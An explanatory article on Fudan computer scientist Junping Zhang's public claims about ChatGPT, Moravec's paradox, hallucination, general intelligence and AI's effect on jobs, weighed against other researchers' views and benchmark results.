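# Junping Zhang on ChatGPT, large language models and claims of general intelligence

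## Who is Junping Zhang, and what has he published about AI?

Junping Zhang (张军平) is a professor of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai who also explains artificial intelligence to the Chinese public through books without equations, short videos and lectures. He has written for years about where AI falls short. Then, in November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose, and many people who had never thought about AI wanted to know how far they could trust it.

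### Career and books

Zhang works in Fudan University's College of Computing and Intelligence Innovation, where he supervises doctoral students. The fullest account of his career is *做科普、当博主，“斜杠”教授不走寻常路*, a friendly profile in the university's own newspaper of 31 May 2026. The "slash" in the title is Chinese slang for a person with several occupations. Zhang started in the 1990s on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple numerical units. He stayed in the field while its mainstream moved between statistical machine learning and deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers. He is also a runner and musician with a snowboarding instructor's certificate, and he once registered as a ride-hailing driver to see how the platform assigns jobs.

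Zhang began writing for the public by accident in 2018, when a reporter from *Science and Technology Daily* asked him to explain generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete and each improves by trying to beat the other. He compared them to a character in a martial-arts novel who trains by making his left hand fight his right. The article was well received, and he followed it with an essay on ScienceNet, a Chinese science website, in whose title he calls deep learning "that 116-year-old granny". He argued that deep learning, like extreme old age, need not follow the traditional rules, provided somebody finds a powerful enough model, which suggests he was not hostile to the technology. In 2020 he joined the first group of science advisers to Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. His best-known video there, from 2021, warns people not to do face verification in the shower,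 because the camera captures more than the face. He told Fudan's newspaper that when AI news makes the public anxious, the job is to supply the antidote at once.

Fudan University lists five books by Zhang about AI: *Intelligent Agents That Love to Make Mistakes* (《爱犯错的智能体》), *A Minimal History of Artificial Intelligence* (《人工智能极简史》), *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence* (《人工智能的边界》), *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans?* (《人工智能会超越人类吗？》) and *Human-Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (《人机混合增强智能》). He has also written two books of advice for graduate students and is working on one about AI and music.

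Zhang was interested in the mistakes of machines before ChatGPT appeared, since the first book predates it. The book's thesis is less clear. Chai Hongfeng (2025), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who wrote the foreword to *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the first book and the short history with explaining AI's past and its shortcomings. He describes their subject but not the first book's argument, and his comments don't show that Zhang foresaw the particular errors of chatbots.

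*The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence* is much better documented. In 2023, as language models spread rapidly, Hunan Science and Technology Press asked Zhang for a book on applications to accompany the short history. He thought applications alone would make a weak book, so he proposed to write about what AI can do, what it cannot, and where it is going. The cover sums up this plan as "Present everywhere, able to do everything? Unlimited future!" The book took nearly two years to write. The four pages that took him longest are about Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who attacked the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do*.

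Zhang wanted to call the book *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, in homage to Dreyfus. Lu Ruqian, a senior computer scientist whom Zhang regards as a teacher, objected that the book also covered AI's uses and prospects. They compromised on "Bounds", which Zhang defends because AI's boundary keeps moving outward. He cites programs that beat a checkers player around 1956, the world chess champion in 1996 and the world Go champion in 2016. (In fact, Garry Kasparov lost only one game to IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, and lost the match in 1997.) Zhang also pointed out, laughing, that "bounds" can mean limits in English, so he had in a sense kept his original view. Both meanings are relevant to his later talks. The book was named one of the "China Good Books" of 2025, one of the highest honours in Chinese publishing, and according to Fudan's newspaper it was the first popular book on AI to be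 chosen.

Chai says the book covers AI in fifteen basic disciplines, then discusses AI's failings at length, then turns to jobs and relations between people and machines. Chai argues for the book from AI's history. The field has gone through several winters, mostly because researchers overestimated how fast it would advance, and Chai sees similar over-optimism now, made worse by bloggers' bad popular science. This argument is Chai's, though Zhang may well agree with it.

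The name is common, so it is easy to confuse Zhang with someone else. Jiangnan University's *ZHANG Junping* (2024), for instance, is the staff page of a literary scholar with a doctorate in comparative literature. The Fudan profile, the newspaper that printed Chai's foreword and both press reports of Zhang's talks in September 2026 all mention Fudan's computing college alongside the name, so they concern the computer scientist.

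### How ChatGPT works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Zhang Xi, Yang Xiaoshan and Xu Changsheng name three key techniques behind it: pre-training, in-context learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (*ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, a 2023 survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences).

Pre-training does most of the work. The network receives a stretch of text and gives every candidate for the next word (strictly, the next word or fragment of a word) a probability. The training procedure checks which word really came next and shifts the network's internal numbers so that this word would have scored higher. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. If it gave that word one chance in two the penalty is about 0.7, and if it gave one chance in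 a hundred, about 4.6. For a whole passage the probabilities multiply:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To write, the model uses the same calculation to pick a likely next word, adds that word to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. This process gives rise to in-context learning, the ability to take up a task from instructions or examples in the user's message without any change to the model's internal numbers.

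A network trained only this way continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Xia Runze and Li Piji (2023) write in *ChatGPT 大模型技术发展与应用* that the output of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was hard to control, contained factual errors and showed poor logical reasoning. OpenAI responded with further training in stages, which the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin also describes in an essay on ChatGPT and research. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of the kind of answer its makers want. Next, people compare several answers to the same question, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which ones people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

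This makes the model far more useful, but it does not check answers against the facts. Raters reward answers that look right to them, so a rater who does not know the facts can reward a wrong answer. Later products added some outside checking. For example, OpenAI's SearchGPT of July 2024 could fetch live information from the web, such as a week's weather in London.

The resulting fault is called hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. The University of Hong Kong's business school (2025) tested 37 Chinese and American models for it and distinguishes two kinds. A factual hallucination conflicts with the real world, because the model has garbled something known or invented something unknown. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the context the model was supposed to follow. It can still be factually correct, for instance when a model adds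 a true fact to a summary of a document that does not contain it.

Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, encountered the factual kind of error early. According to Wenhui Daily's *浪潮翻涌，握住未来发展“金钥匙”* (2023), he asked an early version of ChatGPT for the words of the Tsinghua school song and got confident nonsense. He typed in the correct words, but still got nonsense when he asked several more times. Zhang Bo complained that the program knew its mistake and would not correct it. The mistake probably persisted because a correction typed into one conversation does not retrain the network.

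People disagree about how much a model can learn about the world from text alone, and in particular about whether it can build a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that a system can use to predict and plan. Yuan Yulin (2025), a linguist at the University of Macau, argues in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* that language models do build one, at least approximately. Yuan rejects the comparison with the "Chinese room", the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who swaps Chinese symbols by rule and understands none of them. Yuan prefers to compare the models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows but can work out something about what casts them. Yuan's evidence is that sentences containing the noun "table" or the adjective "hungry" carry a lot of information about what people do with tables and how hunger makes them act, so a network that predicts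 such sentences well has to learn some of it. This argument makes an approximate world model plausible, but only tests can show how reliable the approximation is.

Yuan also thinks that language models can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. Speakers differ widely on what counts as AGI. In July 2023 Zhang Bo said that ChatGPT showed "sparks" of AGI because it conversed like a person and, unlike earlier systems, was not confined to one task in one field. A program could meet both conditions and still fail at much of what people do, so any claim that AGI is near or far needs to include the speaker's definition.

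Machine consciousness means subjective experience in a machine. It is distinct from intelligent behaviour, and a system might have either without the other. In *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, an article in the China Computer Federation's magazine, Li Guojie (2026) insists that artificial intelligence is not artificial consciousness and wants people to stop talking about "endowing machines with consciousness". Li worries instead about unconscious intelligence that acts on the world without a kill switch. The last term, Moravec's paradox, is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Zhang relies on it in both of his reported talks of 2026.

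### China in early 2023

Wenhui Daily (2023) wrote on 26 February that Chinese technology companies looked caught off guard. At the time, nearly every large company was preparing a rival to ChatGPT, but none had a firm launch date. Baidu planned to open its chatbot to the public in March and build it into its search engine. Alibaba's employees were testing its chatbot. JD.com, Huawei and NetEase confirmed that they were developing products, and NetEase's education arm was trying the technology for spoken-language tutoring and marking essays. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, promised to include a version in its learning devices by May.

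Fudan released its own ChatGPT-like model sooner. A team under Qiu Xipeng, a specialist in language processing, released MOSS on 20 February, and requests for access, interviews and investment arrived the same day. Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023) reports that during testing in January, a doctoral student, Sun Tianxiang, typed a question in Chinese and MOSS answered correctly in English, although Chinese made up less than 0.1% of its training data and nobody had taught it to translate. Qiu could not sleep that night. He compared MOSS to a clever child and thought it showed the potential to become a framework for AGI. So this kind of optimism existed at Zhang's own university as well as at companies with something to sell.

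In SHINE's *Challenges and risks about ChatGPT under discussion among professors and experts*, Xie Xuefang of Tongji University called students' use of ChatGPT in papers plagiarism and rejected it. Zang Zhipeng of East China University of Political Science and Law welcomed ChatGPT for teaching and learning but wanted any AI-generated text in research and official papers to be clearly labeled. Shanghai's universities already had anti-plagiarism software and began upgrading it.

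### What Zhang has said since, and where

None of Zhang's essays from 2022 and 2023 was available to read, so how he judged ChatGPT when it was new is unknown and can't be compared with Qiu's excitement. The dated record starts in the summer of 2025 with his book *The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence*, which *Hunan Daily* announced on 2 August as just out, and continues with press reports. The book is his own text and presumably his most considered statement. He also wrote books on whether AI will surpass humans and on human-machine hybrid intelligence, but Fudan's list gives no years for them.

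The profile of 31 May 2026 quotes him often and at length. An intern reporter, Zhang Qian, wrote it for the university's newspaper to mark the book award, so it is good evidence of how Junping Zhang came to write and what he meant by "bounds". It contains very little about what language models get wrong.

On 12 September 2026 Zhang gave a talk entitled "The Age of Artificial Intelligence: How Can Humans Coexist?" (《人工智能时代:人类如何共存？》) at the Inclusion conference on the Bund, a technology conference in Shanghai. The talk was part of a forum on how AI replaces human work, run jointly by Fudan's School of Philosophy and Yicai, a financial news organisation. Yicai published its report, *复旦大学教授张军平：AI时代人类需守住三种能力* (2026), the same afternoon. It was therefore covering an event it had co-hosted, and the report includes no questions or objections from anybody. The report is useful for three passages that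 quote Zhang directly. In one, he explains why machines do well at tasks that people can standardise and badly at some that people find simple. In the others, he discusses the lack of individuality in what AI produces and whether simple rules can describe the human mind. The reporter paraphrases everything else, including Zhang's views on jobs and his forecast that many academic disciplines may merge into the framework of AI research.

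Zhang then gave a public lecture in Shanghai's Yangpu district, the sixth in a series of "master classes" that the publicity department of the district's Communist Party committee organises for residents. Wenhui Daily's *小狗会的题AI却不会，这场讲座让人“放下焦虑”* (2026), which the web portal Sina carried on 28 September, gives no title for the lecture and dates it only as "recently". The headline refers to getting a long bamboo pole through a city gate, as a problem that a puppy can solve and AI cannot. The report is mostly summary. It quotes Zhang directly in only one sentence, on what is difficult for humans and what is difficult for machines, and gives more space in total to two audience members. One of them, a mother who had worried that her child would rely on AI too much, left thinking that guidance works better than a ban.

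The two talks look like much the same material delivered a couple of weeks apart. Both go from checkers through chess to Go, focus on the same paradox, and end by advising people to cultivate their individuality and a mixture of skills. Where the reports agree, they are good evidence that Zhang holds the view and was not misquoted, but their agreement adds no further argument for it.

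## What does he say language models get wrong, and does the evidence bear him out?

### The bamboo pole

According to Wenhui Daily, Zhang told his Yangpu audience that large models know a great deal of mathematics but may go wrong on questions like how to get a ten-metre bamboo pole through a city gate, while a puppy knows to turn the pole and walk through. He was citing the example, so it may not be his own.

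People carry a pole through a gate end-on, so only its thickness has to fit the opening, and its length doesn't matter as long as there is a straight run on both sides. A model that treats the gate as a flat rectangle, and the pole as a line lying in it, will instead compare the pole's length with the gate's diagonal, the longest straight line that fits in the opening. If the gate is 3 metres wide and 4 metres high, the diagonal is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres by Pythagoras's theorem, and the model will answer that the pole is twice as long as the opening allows.

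A model might plausibly make this mistake because mathematics books often include problems about poles in flat doorways. *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese classic about two thousand years old, describes a pole that is 4 feet too long for a door when held sideways and 2 feet too long when held upright, but fits exactly along the diagonal. (The door is 6 feet by 8 and the pole is 10.) A model that has learned from many such problems could mistake the city gate for another one. People have at least joked about making the same mistake. In *Forest of Laughter*, an ancient Chinese joke collection, a man tries to get a long pole through a city gate upright, then crosswise, and then saws it in half on the advice of a passing old man.

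Wenhui Daily names neither the model nor the prompt, and says only that models "may" get the answer wrong, which a single wrong reply would make true. Nobody seems to have published a test of the pole puzzle on the models of 2026. A good test would ask the question many times in different words and include things that can't pass, such as a boulder 5 metres across, because a model that always answers yes would also get the pole right.

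The comparison with the dog is also a little unfair. A dog that hits the doorposts with a long stick feels the bump and tries again, whereas a chatbot usually gets one attempt, in words, without a real gate to test its answer on.

Still, failures on easy problems might be a sign of a larger problem. A 2025 forum post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, describes how several models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, failed at simple tasks such as a sliding puzzle. According to the post, training on any of these tasks would fix the failure, but if all the models' other training didn't carry over to something so simple, they may not cope with reasoning that is really new. Marina Danilevsky, whom IBM quotes on a similar puzzle about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom (an upside-down cup), explains that correcting one mistake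 at a time doesn't help much because each correction competes with many millions of other pieces of training data. The makers also can't run a new training cycle for every mistake.

So a company could fix a model's answer to the pole puzzle without making the model able to solve similar puzzles. That supports Zhang's general suspicion. But the models in the post are several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence about the models people were using when he spoke.

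### Moravec's paradox

Zhang treats the pole as a case of Moravec's paradox. Yicai quotes him as saying that once a task related to learning can be standardised and turned into a procedure, AI can do it better than people. He says that what people find simple is hard for machines because it comes from nearly 4 billion years of natural evolution, and AI can't easily imitate the result.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He thought the sensory and motor parts of the brain held a billion years of experience, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, reasoning isn't very hard in itself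 and only seems so because humans are new to it.

Zhang makes a stronger claim than Erdil (2024), whose *Moravec's paradox and its implications* says only that difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Zhang describes a reversal, in which tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and vice versa. If that were right, human difficulty would be an excellent guide to what is hard for machines, whereas a weak correlation makes it a poor one.

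Arvind Narayanan, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts that the reversal exists. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it comes from the choice of examples. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they talk about the rest. If 100 tasks were split evenly into those easy for both, hard for both, hard only for people and hard only for machines, there would be no correlation between what people find hard and what machines find hard. Leaving out the 50 tasks on which people and machines agree would produce a perfect reversal among the other 50.

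This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law, but it doesn't make any of the examples false. Robots still have trouble with ordinary movement. Fortune China's *专家称机器人仍难完成简单的人类动作* (2025) reports a conference at which speakers warned that robots able to do backflips often couldn't climb stairs or carry a cup of water. One speaker, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics start-up Skild AI, showed a video of its robot bounding along a pavement and pointed out that it was interacting only with the ground. People picking up a bottle use their eyes to correct the movement continuously, and he thinks this is the hard part.

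The evolutionary explanation holds up less well than the observation. Eyes evolved more than 500 million years ago, yet between 2011 and 2013, as Narayanan notes, computers suddenly became much better at recognising objects because researchers had begun to run deep learning on graphics chips. The main ideas of deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. A forecast based on the evolutionary age of vision would have missed the improvement.

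Language is also awkward for the theory. It is very recent in evolutionary terms, so conversation should have been one of the first skills machines mastered, but they didn't master it until the 2020s. Yuan quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's 1994 list of things a four-year-old could do but machines could not: recognise a face, lift a pencil, walk across a room, answer a question. Phones can now recognise faces and answer questions. Yuan also mentions that GPT-4 could solve the old river-crossing puzzle but couldn't reliably tell whether 9.8 or 9.11 was larger. Most adults find comparing decimals easy, even though humans didn't evolve to do it.

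A defender could reply that recently evolved abilities depend on older ones. Narayanan himself suspects that reasoning can't be separated from everything animal brains learned before it. But if every human skill depends on ancient abilities, we can't use a skill's age to judge how hard it is.

The figure of 4 billion years is also a flawed measure of difficulty. For most of that time there were no animals, so nothing was learning to walk or see. And evolution is a slow way to search. Sun Changyin (2025), in *“试错”驱动的具身智能学习及进化*, describes it as an extremely long and wasteful process of trial and error by random mutation, so the time it took is partly a measure of that waste. Engineers can copy a working design, share data and aim at a goal, none of which evolution can do.

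The other half of Zhang's explanation, about standardised tasks, holds up better and doesn't depend on evolution. Narayanan similarly distinguishes closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and a program gets instant, accurate feedback on millions of attempts, from open domains such as law, where such feedback isn't available. This would explain why AI mastered checkers early and why carrying a cup of water across a cluttered room is hard for it. If this is right, tasks should also become easier for AI as people find ways to check the results automatically, regardless of how long ago the abilities involved evolved in humans.

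### Statistics and individuality

Zhang's third complaint is about style. In the talk that Yicai reported, he said that however powerful AI is, "in essence, what it outputs is still a statistical result", which cannot reflect individuality. He concluded that a personal point of view and *huorengan*, the sense that a living person is behind the words, matter more in the age of AI.

The premise is true of language models, but it doesn't follow that they must write like the average person. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the program favours likely words when it picks the next one. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three possible words have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, setting T to 0.5 changes them to about 91%, 7% and 2%, which makes the text more predictable. Setting T to 2 changes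 them to about 52%, 28% and 20%, which makes the text stranger. Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang (2026), in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值*, treat this setting as a trade-off between accuracy and creativity.

Randomness isn't the same as individuality, because a writer with a style makes the same odd choices again and again. The better reply to Zhang is that the model's probabilities depend on everything already in the conversation. A model given a hundred pages of somebody's letters and asked for another predicts what would follow those letters, rather than what people in general would write. The imitation may be poor, but the reason can't simply be that the method is statistical.

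Zhang's own history of AI includes a case that should make him doubt that statistics can only give us averages. He told the Yangpu audience about move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which professionals took for a blunder and later recognised as a brilliant move that thousands of years of human play had never produced. AlphaGo is also a statistical learner. Move 37 doesn't prove that chatbots are original, though, because AlphaGo, unlike a chatbot, could play against itself and find out who won, so it wasn't tied to human examples.

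Zhang's claim is easier to defend if individuality means having lived a particular life and speaking from it, since a model has no childhood to write about. His remark about *huorengan* suggests that he means something like this. But then his argument is about what readers want from an author, and it depends very little on the statistics.

Zhang does not say in either press report that language models understand nothing, though many people do. In the Yicai report he says nearly the opposite about statistical learning. He argues that there is no need to describe the human mind with the simple rules civilisation has come up with so far, because AI can learn more complex ones with enough data and computing power. The Fudan philosopher Xu does make the stronger claim. He argued in 2023 that ChatGPT mechanically copies what "people in general" think. He also tested it on dialogue for literary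 characters, found that it reproduced stock conversation and missed their inner conflicts, and concluded that it has no real insight into the mind. That test used an early ChatGPT, and its conclusion should not be attributed to Zhang.

Yuan gives the best reply to this stronger claim and, like Zhang, he starts from Moravec's paradox. To support his idea of an approximate world model, he took the first 500 sentences containing the Chinese word for "table" in a corpus and picked out 33. Those 33 were enough to show what tables are made of, what shapes they come in, and that a person who hits one gets a bump on the head, and a language model is trained on far more text than that.

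Yuan then borrows from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, who rejects the phrase "just statistics". Old language programs kept a table of which words tend to follow which, but a modern network turns each word into a large set of learned features that affect one another. Asked who James's wife is, it combines the features of "James" with those of "wife" and selects the person who fits best. Hinton thinks this is understanding if the word means building a complex internal representation of a concept, but he agrees that the models don't grasp concepts in the same way as humans.

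Hinton also gave GPT-4 an everyday puzzle. His rooms are blue, white or yellow, the yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to paint only the blue rooms, which takes the kind of practical reasoning that the bamboo pole puzzle is meant to show models lack. Both examples are limited evidence, because each is a single answer to a single puzzle.

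Yuan also reports a proper test that went less well. Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict how actions such as boiling water would change a simulated world described in text, and it was right only about 60% of the time. If errors at each step were independent, it would get a chain of five steps right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), which is far too unreliable for planning. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, took the result as support for his view that they aren't world models. Others replied that 60% without special training shows they are world models to some degree. Both can be right, because an approximate model may be good enough for conversation but too poor for planning. The test dates from 2024, though, so it is weak evidence about current models.

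### Hallucination

Zhang doesn't discuss hallucination in either of the September reports, so an explanation has to come from others, such as his Fudan colleague Su Hao, who spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. Su directs the university's institute for general physical intelligence, which works on AI that acts in the physical world, and he blames hallucination largely on the lack of a body. In his speech, *物理智能：从幻觉到现实* (2026), Su says that language is only a projection of the world. He argues that a model can describe a cup breaking on the floor but has never felt the weight of one, so nothing ties its knowledge to reality and it can't tell when it is wrong.

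Su divides physical knowledge into six levels: which objects exist, what state they are in, how they move and change, what they are useful for, what state somebody wants them to be in, and how to bring it about. He argues that the higher levels are poorly recorded. Online video is plentiful but doesn't capture force or touch, textbook equations are exact but describe idealised situations, and data from real robots includes force but is scarce. He proposes letting machines make predictions, act on them and be corrected by what happens. The bamboo pole example fits this account fairly well, since the dog has had practice with sticks.

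It is much harder to see how a body would help with ordinary facts. Yuan describes a user who asked SearchGPT for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. It listed one as running from 29 July to 16 August, but the organisers' dates were 29 June to 27 July. Experience of handling physical objects would not have prevented that mistake. Yuan's other example shows that people make factual errors too, even though they have bodies. Dong Yuhui, a popular Chinese livestream host, told his audience in 2024 that Marie Curie had discovered uranium, invented the X-ray machine and won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

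*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) instead argues that training and grading reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions will score about 20 if it always guesses, but about 80 of its answers will be false. If it always says "I don't know", it will state no falsehoods but score zero. Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

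If each wrong answer loses c points, a guess with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p)c points on average, so guessing raises the average score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is above 75%. Developers can change the scoring in this way without building a robot, but it works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well.

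Pre-training also contributes to the problem. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the best a model can do is spread its probability over all 365 days, which accurately reflects its lack of information. But when the model writes a date, it has to pick one, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. This is close to Yuan's own explanation, that a language model has no stored record to look up. Yu and colleagues also think engineers can't completely eliminate hallucination, because it is closely tied to the probabilistic nature of these systems, and they suggest tolerating more of it in some uses than in others.

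The University of Hong Kong's 2025 comparison of 37 models gives the grading account some indirect support. GPT-5 ranked first and second, in its thinking and automatic modes, followed by the Claude 4 Opus series. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro did best among the Chinese models but was well behind the leaders. None of these systems learned by living in a body, so the differences must come from something else, such as training, size or time spent on an answer. The models were generally better at staying faithful to a given text than at getting facts right.

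A ranking doesn't show how often the top model is wrong. Users need both its error rate and the number of questions it declined to answer, because a model can avoid hallucinating by not answering.

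## How does he answer claims about general intelligence, consciousness and the replacement of people?

### The claims of 2023

Less than two weeks after his Fudan team released MOSS, Qiu Xipeng said he expected AGI in "maybe five to 10 years" (Lin 2023, *Professor*, China Daily, 2 March). China Daily defined AGI as machine intelligence that can solve problems as well as a human. Qiu thought that by then people would accept it the way they accept search engines. His prediction covers 2028 to 2033, so it is too early to judge. In July he told Wenhui Daily that large models had already overtaken most adults in some abilities, which is a much weaker claim, since a pocket calculator also outperforms most adults at arithmetic.

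Zhang Bo of Tsinghua was more careful that month. Wenhui Daily reported that he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that ChatGPT was a step towards AGI but not AGI itself, because it had reached human-like behaviour only in language. He credited three breakthroughs: representing the meaning of words as lists of numbers, the transformer (a network design that weighs each word against the others around it), and training by predicting the next word. The Fudan philosopher Xu saw ChatGPT as old chatbot technology combined with deep learning and trained on an enormous amount of text, with no real scientific innovation.

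Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) set a stricter standard in *Brain in a Vat*. (Zhang here is Chi Zhang, and Zhu is Zhu Songchun.) They argue that a generally intelligent agent can perform unlimited tasks, generates new tasks for itself, has a system of values that gives rise to those tasks, and has a world model that reflects reality. A program that answered every question correctly would still fail this standard if it never set itself a task. They also think the usual tests overstate what language models can do.

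Junping Zhang's 2023 essays are unavailable, so this section relies on press reports of his two talks in September 2026. Neither report shows him using the term AGI, defining it or giving a date for it. He instead discusses what will and won't be easy for AI.

### What he expects of AI now

Zhang is quite optimistic about anything a machine can learn. His favourite evidence is AlphaGo and its move 37. According to Yicai's summary, he takes AlphaGo to show that AI can depart from traditional human thinking and learn from scratch.

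The second part needs a correction. The 2016 AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was the one that started with only the rules. Move 37 is interesting because the program had learned from people. The network that predicted human moves estimated the chance of a person playing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo chose it anyway, because it also searched through possible continuations and used a second network to estimate who would win from each position. This let it judge a move by something other than whether a person would play it. The correction doesn't undermine Zhang's point, but AlphaGo Zero is better evidence for it.

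He extends the same optimism to science. In the lecture that Wenhui Daily covered, he said that tools that used to complete lines of code are turning into fully automated research interns, leaving people to specify what they want and check the results. Yicai also reports his view that many disciplines may come under the framework of AI research in the long run. This is hardly controversial if it means that most researchers will work with AI, but a shared tool isn't enough to make linguistics or chemistry a branch of AI. Biology, for example, remained a separate discipline after statistics spread through nearly every science in the twentieth century.

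Junping Zhang's most ambitious idea is that AI could learn regularities more complex than the rules people have written down, which he calls one potential direction for the field. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang Bo's view in 2023 that progress needed knowledge as well as data, algorithms and computing power, and that researchers had to work out how the models operate inside. A regularity too complex for people to have found may also be too complex for them to understand once a network has found it. They could still test the network's predictions, but they would have no way to tell in advance when those predictions would fail.

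But he also says that machines can't easily imitate what evolution built. He therefore expects AI to do very well at what people learn from books and training, and much less well at what people are born ready to do.

### The evidence from tests and robots

The evidence for the first half of that position is strong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may be much quicker. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is more than threefold growth each year. If that pace held, it would double three more times in the 21 months to December 2026 and reach about eight hours, a full working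 day.

These are largely software tasks whose results a program can check, and Zhang's rule about standardised work implies that machines should do best on such tasks. A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers to let a machine do the job unsupervised.

The second half of his position is less secure. The first ARC-AGI test, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids, and the solver has to work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. Most people find them fairly easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its successor GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%, or about 88% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained it partly on the test's public examples, so the type of puzzle was not new to it. Even so, the gap between people and models, which had barely narrowed in four years, mostly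 closed within one. When ARC-AGI-3, a later version made of interactive games with no stated rules, launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. The history of the first test is a reason not to treat this new gap as permanent.

Zhang could answer that a test with a score is by definition standardised, so his rule covers it. It probably does, but then the rule is much less reassuring than it seems, because people can invent a score for many things they now do by instinct.

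Zhang could also answer that the ARC tests take place on a screen, and that evolution's real achievement was the body. This is a better argument, though it may not hold for long. In Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says that robots might match people at everyday physical work within two or three years (between mid-2028 and mid-2029). He means matching the common sense of a manual worker, which he calls very difficult.

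Huang's own account of the obstacles makes the date look optimistic. A robot needs to predict what will happen to the objects around it with little computation. He says that a person in the dark can notice a single photon, and that the brain activates very little of itself in response. A robot that takes in thirty images a second at a million pixels each has to process 30 million pixels a second, nearly all of them irrelevant. Huang wants robots to have this human kind of efficiency within the same two or three years, but he says that work on it has only just started and that a general world model for robots is still at an early stage.

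Forecasts about machines in the physical world have been too optimistic before. According to Wenhui Daily, Elon Musk told the Shanghai conference in July 2023 that Tesla would probably reach full self-driving, with no human driver needed, later that year. Tesla did not reach it that year. Huang works on different machines, so one missed date doesn't refute his forecast, but it is a reason to treat it as the early end of a range.

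On the other side, Huang describes a way of training robots that resembles the one behind AlphaGo. Two small table-tennis robots play each other with nobody present, so collecting data costs only the electricity. Once they are good enough, they can work as practice partners in sports halls, where paying customers will supply more data. Unlike table tennis, plumbing has no score, and collecting data would be expensive if a robot flooded kitchens while learning.

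### Jobs

Zhang's forecast about work is based on his view of what machines can do easily. He considers standardised white-collar jobs that depend on learning more exposed to AI, and manual jobs harder to replace. He also expects new occupations, such as the "AI interpreter" (AI解读师). According to Yicai, he said this occupation may appear in future, while Wenhui Daily writes as if it already exists. Neither report explains what an AI interpreter does. He may mean someone who explains AI output to a patient or a judge, which would be useful if AI learns regularities that people can't easily follow, but this is a guess.

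In Yangpu he supported the forecast with one from the American AI company Anthropic about the rate at which AI will replace people. Wenhui Daily gives no figure, date or title for Anthropic's forecast, and doesn't specify whether the rate counts tasks or jobs. The distinction matters because replacing 50% of tasks can mean no job losses or a lot of them. Suppose AI takes over half of the work in an accounts office, so that each accountant can handle twice as many clients. If demand for accounting doubles, nobody needs to go. If it rises by half, the office needs 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, of its old staff.

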